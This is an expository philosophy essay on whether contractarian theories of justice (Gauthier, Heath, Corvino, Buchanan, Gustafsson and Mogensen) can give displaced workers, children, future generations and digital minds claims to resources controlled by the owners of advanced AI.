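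In *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, Kevin Sauvé objected that Gauthier's list of the marks of an advanced society omits a society's ability to sustain its standard of living. He also argued that constrained maximization can't solve the problem of cooperation between generations. In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, Heath (1997) used a repeated game to defend Gauthier.

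In Arrhenius's simplified version of Heath's game, people live for eighty years and one is born every twenty, so four people share a cornfield in each period. The oldest never cooperates, because he will die before anyone can punish him. If the other three cooperate, he gets 9 and they get 6 each. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3. Someone who cooperates until his last period receives 27 over his life. Someone who refuses from the start receives only 16, because the others then stop cooperating too.

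Now suppose people in the first period can use a fertilizer that increases their harvest but ruins the soil from the fifth period on. People in the fourth period would have no future cooperation to lose, so they would refuse to cooperate. People in the third period would foresee this and refuse as well, and so on back to the first. Using the fertilizer would therefore leave everyone with 3. Heath concludes that each generation can threaten all earlier ones, and that only a policy fair to every generation can last.

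Arrhenius doubts that we can rely on this kind of reasoning backward from the last period, since it leads to paradoxes elsewhere. He also shows that the living could exploit later generations even if the reasoning is sound. If the soil recovers after one period, people who live through the bad period still do better by cooperating in the others. The first users can then take 9 each instead of 6, with 12 for the oldest, and leave the people of the fifth period with no harvest. A later generation could do the same.

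The living could also reduce the gains from later cooperation until later people did barely better by cooperating than by working alone. Later people would still cooperate, because a tiny gain is better than none. Or the living could damage the environment so badly that people who refused to cooperate would get 0 and people who cooperated would get 1. Later generations would then have to cooperate to survive.

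Something similar could happen if present people owned every galaxy. Beings born later would have almost no matter or energy of their own to fall back on, so they would accept nearly any terms the owners offered. Gauthier's chain would remain unbroken, but it wouldn't give those later beings a fair share.

Heath tries to exclude such results by having the generations choose among stable policies through an imaginary bargain that roughly equalizes their gains. Arrhenius replies that this abandons mutual advantage, since rational self-interest doesn't require anyone to accept the result. If the imaginary bargain alone determines the result, he asks, why appeal to rationality at all? Anyone who defends the claims of present people by adding a requirement of equal shares for everyone alive has to answer the same question.

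The chain also depends on old people needing young ones. If machines grow the corn and nurse the sick, you have no reason to save £10,000 for your nephew. Future people have some claim while the chain holds. But the machines that break it would also make workers unnecessary, so by then most present people may have lost their claims.

Corvino argues that we depend on future people more directly. The Channel Tunnel cost £9.5 billion and employed more than 15,000 workers, and private investors financed it largely because they expected people not yet born to use it. Its owner paid no dividend until 2009, fifteen years after the tunnel was finished. Corvino also imagines astronomers discovering that the Sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, nobody would want to make long-term loans or invest in research. Lenders in 2040 would foresee this and lend less, so even people who would die before the explosion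 would become poorer.

He distinguishes this from Samuel Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture", which holds that many of our activities would lose their value for us if humanity were about to end. Corvino agrees that they would lose some value, but he thinks the economic damage would be worse. A cancer researcher who secretly learned that no more children would ever be born might continue her work for the salary, the respect and the intellectual pleasure, but if everyone knew, she would lose her funding.

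This is a reason of mutual advantage, and it counts against excluding the unborn. But Corvino admits that the unborn can't refuse whatever we offer them. He concludes that we owe them only enough to carry on the projects we have started, and only while we gain more than we give up by providing it. Future people might be able to carry on those projects without owning any stars.

Basing claims on expected benefits also fails to protect displaced workers. Suppose a controller plans to build a trillion digital minds and borrows money today against the work he expects from them. He benefits from them before they exist, while he expects nothing from a villager in Malawi. If expected benefits are enough for a claim, some future beings would have stronger claims than most people alive. The argument for present people was meant to show the opposite.

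### Claims from past cooperation

An accountant who worked for thirty years before AI replaced her could say that she has already earned her share. Gauthier accepts this argument for old people. In a note to the extract in Farrelly, he says that care of the aged is not the problem, because they earned their benefits through earlier work.

But the controllers gain nothing today by rewarding work they no longer need. Corvino, citing Heath, explains that self-interested workers might pay for other people's pensions because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. Controllers whose machines will support them in old age have no such expectation. The accountant therefore needs a principle of fairness, which Allen Buchanan calls justice as fair reciprocity. Under this principle, people who benefit from others' contributions to a joint enterprise owe those others something in return.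 The principle is plausible, but people can owe this return even when they would be better off not giving it.

It also covers only contributors. About a quarter of the people alive are under fifteen, and most of them have never held a job. A child who is five at the time of the AI transition, or someone severely disabled from birth, might never contribute to the economy. Even the accountant's claim may be small, since her employers paid her for her work and she did nothing to make the galaxies.

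Allen Buchanan thinks justice as reciprocity is more plausible if it gives rights to potential contributors, since otherwise normal children would have none. But whether someone can contribute depends on the economy they live in. In his example, a person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to work in a society that relies on written instructions but could manage well among hunter-gatherers. When the more capable people choose a more demanding economy, they gain, and some others lose their status as contributors. Buchanan argues that the choice of economy is itself a question of justice, and that justice as reciprocity can't answer it because the theory covers only what contributors within a given economy owe one another.

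The AI transition would be the largest such choice anyone has made, turning most people from contributors into noncontributors without changing their abilities. A contractarian could avoid excluding them by counting everyone who could contribute to some possible economy. The five-year-old would then have a claim, but so would someone born in 2300 or a digital mind.

Fairness to past contributors also creates a problem about the dead. Miners, teachers and mathematicians of earlier centuries did much of the work that made AI possible, and present people can't repay them. One traditional answer, which Corvino calls descending indirect reciprocity, is that each generation owes something to the next because it received something from the one before. If present people accept that principle to explain what they owe for their inheritance, they must share the endowment with the future people they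 wanted to exclude.

### Whether only existing people can be wronged

The most promising way to include all present people and still exclude future beings is to say that a distribution can wrong only people who exist. This rule includes the five-year-old and the person disabled from birth, and it excludes the unborn and digital minds that nobody has made.

The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, supports this view. Who is born depends on which people have children together and when, so any large change in society changes who is born. Suppose present people divide up all the galaxies, and Ada is born in 2300 owning nothing. If they had set aside a share for later generations, her ancestors would have led different lives, and other people would have been born instead of her. As long as her life is worth living, she can't claim that the division made her worse off.

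Cormack (2019) replies in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* that we can wrong future people without harming them, because they will have rights. An example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka makes this plausible. A couple conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them to hand it over as a slave. The child would not have existed without the deal, and its life may still be worth living, but most people would say the couple have wronged it. A company that created digital minds to enslave them would be in the same position.

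Ada also has a complaint that avoids the non-identity problem. Owning a galaxy means continually keeping other people out of it. If she asks for one unused star and the owners' machines turn her away, the refusal can't affect whether she was born, because she already exists. It could therefore wrong her even if a distribution can wrong only existing people. The owners can point to the original division, but they would need to explain why it binds someone who had no part in it.

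The idea that only existing people can be wronged comes from a moral view about victims, and it gives the controllers no self-interested reason to share. They lose just as much by giving a star to someone alive now as by giving it to someone born later. Even if only existing people can be wronged, it doesn't follow that the controllers would wrong any of them by keeping everything.

A person could add the premise that everyone who exists has equal standing. The resulting position would be consistent, and it would include all present people while excluding future beings until they come into existence. But its conclusions would no longer depend on mutual advantage. It would also require either redividing the resources whenever someone was born or denying a share to a baby born one minute after the deadline.

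### What contractualists put in place of power

Contractualists start from equal standing, but they also have trouble including people who don't exist yet. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people don't know which generation they belong to. But if they know they all belong to the same one, they seem to have no reason to save for later generations, because earlier generations have already saved or failed to save. Jane English and Rawls proposed that people behind the veil must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

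In *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) find this condition arbitrary and identify a harder problem. Suppose the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save so that a second generation will exist and live much better. If the people behind the veil believe their choice determines whether the second generation exists, they can infer from their own existence that they belong to the first, and so they will save nothing.

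Gustafsson and Mogensen instead suppose that these people treat their choice as evidence of which principles society has always had and will keep, rather than as a cause of its having them. These people then follow evidential decision theory, on which you should choose what you would most like to learn that you will choose. Agreeing to save is good news, because it suggests that earlier generations saved too. It also suggests that there is a second generation, to which they may belong.

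They must still decide how to count people who may never exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen consider a choice in which saving leads to a second generation only half of the time:

| What happens | First generation's well-being | Second generation's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| They don't save | 5 | Doesn't exist |
| They save, and a second generation follows | 1 | 13 |
| They save, and no second generation follows | 1 | Doesn't exist |

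One method averages what each generation can expect if it exists, which is 1 for the first and 13 for the second. Saving then scores 7, compared with 5 for not saving. A second method treats the three positions people might occupy after saving as equally likely, so saving also scores 5. A third averages well-being within each outcome and weights that average by the outcome's probability. Saving then scores half of 7 plus half of 1, or 4, so they should not save.

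Gustafsson and Mogensen favor the third method because the other two can lead people, through a series of choices, to a result that is worse for everyone. In one case, the method that scored saving at 7 would leave the only people who exist with 2 or 10, depending on chance, when another plan would have given them 3 or 11 in the same circumstances. People behind the veil would therefore choose to maximize expected average well-being.

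This principle gives future people great weight if there will be many of them. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and 8 trillion will live later. If present people take nearly everything, they might each have a well-being of 100 and later people 10, which makes the average about 10.1. If everyone shares, each person might have 60, which makes the average 60. Someone who didn't know when they would live would choose to share.

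But if present people could have 100 each by leaving no descendants, the average would be 100, and the principle would rank that above sharing. It forbids present people to take the galaxies and leave their descendants poor, but it may permit them to take the galaxies and have no descendants, which is an odd result for a theory meant to protect future generations. Gustafsson and Mogensen acknowledge other well-known objections to average utilitarianism, including that it can rank adding a few miserable people above adding many people whose lives are good but below average. They argue that these objections wouldn't move self-interested people behind the veil, but allow that the objections may count against the whole approach.

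Contractualism also doesn't automatically include digital minds. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, point out that theories like Rawls's look for principles that "we all" could accept, and so must first determine who "we all" are. A contractualist could decide that digital minds don't count as persons, but would have to base this on what those minds are like, not on their inability to bargain with us before they exist.

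### Accepting that the controllers win

A contractarian can also accept that most people will lose their claims and deny that this refutes his theory. Gauthier accepted the exclusion of people who can't contribute. In a passage that Allen Buchanan quotes, he connects this exclusion with technology, saying that medicine is making possible ever larger transfers to people who lower the average level of well-being. If AI leaves billions more people unable to contribute, Gauthier's reason for exclusion would apply to them too.

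This reply is stronger than it may sound. Contractarians want to answer the skeptic who asks why he should be moral, and their answer, as Arrhenius puts it, is "For your own good." A theory that gave claims to everyone, however powerless, would need a different answer. The critics' main evidence is that most people find the result appalling, but contractarians set out to derive morality without relying on such reactions. They can also say that people's moral feelings developed when nearly everyone needed their neighbors.

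The reply is a bigger problem for Gauthier than it would be for Hume. Allen Buchanan points out that if all moral rights depend on contributing, using noncontributors in experiments on pain would violate nobody's rights. Hume could still condemn the experiments as inhumane, but Gauthier means his theory to cover morality in general, so he could say only that people with normal sympathies would hate them.

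Anyone who takes this position must also give up the conclusion that present people may divide the cosmic endowment among themselves. The position supports only the conclusion that people with leverage may divide it, and its proponent has no reason to expect to be one of them.

If the controllers owe displaced workers no justice because neither group gains from dealing with the other, the workers owe the controllers none either. The workers would have no duty of justice to respect the controllers' title to the galaxies, or even to their data centers. People who wrecked a data center might be reckless and would probably go to prison, but on this theory they would not have treated the owners unjustly. Controllers who want other people to respect their property as a matter of justice would have to offer those people something in return.
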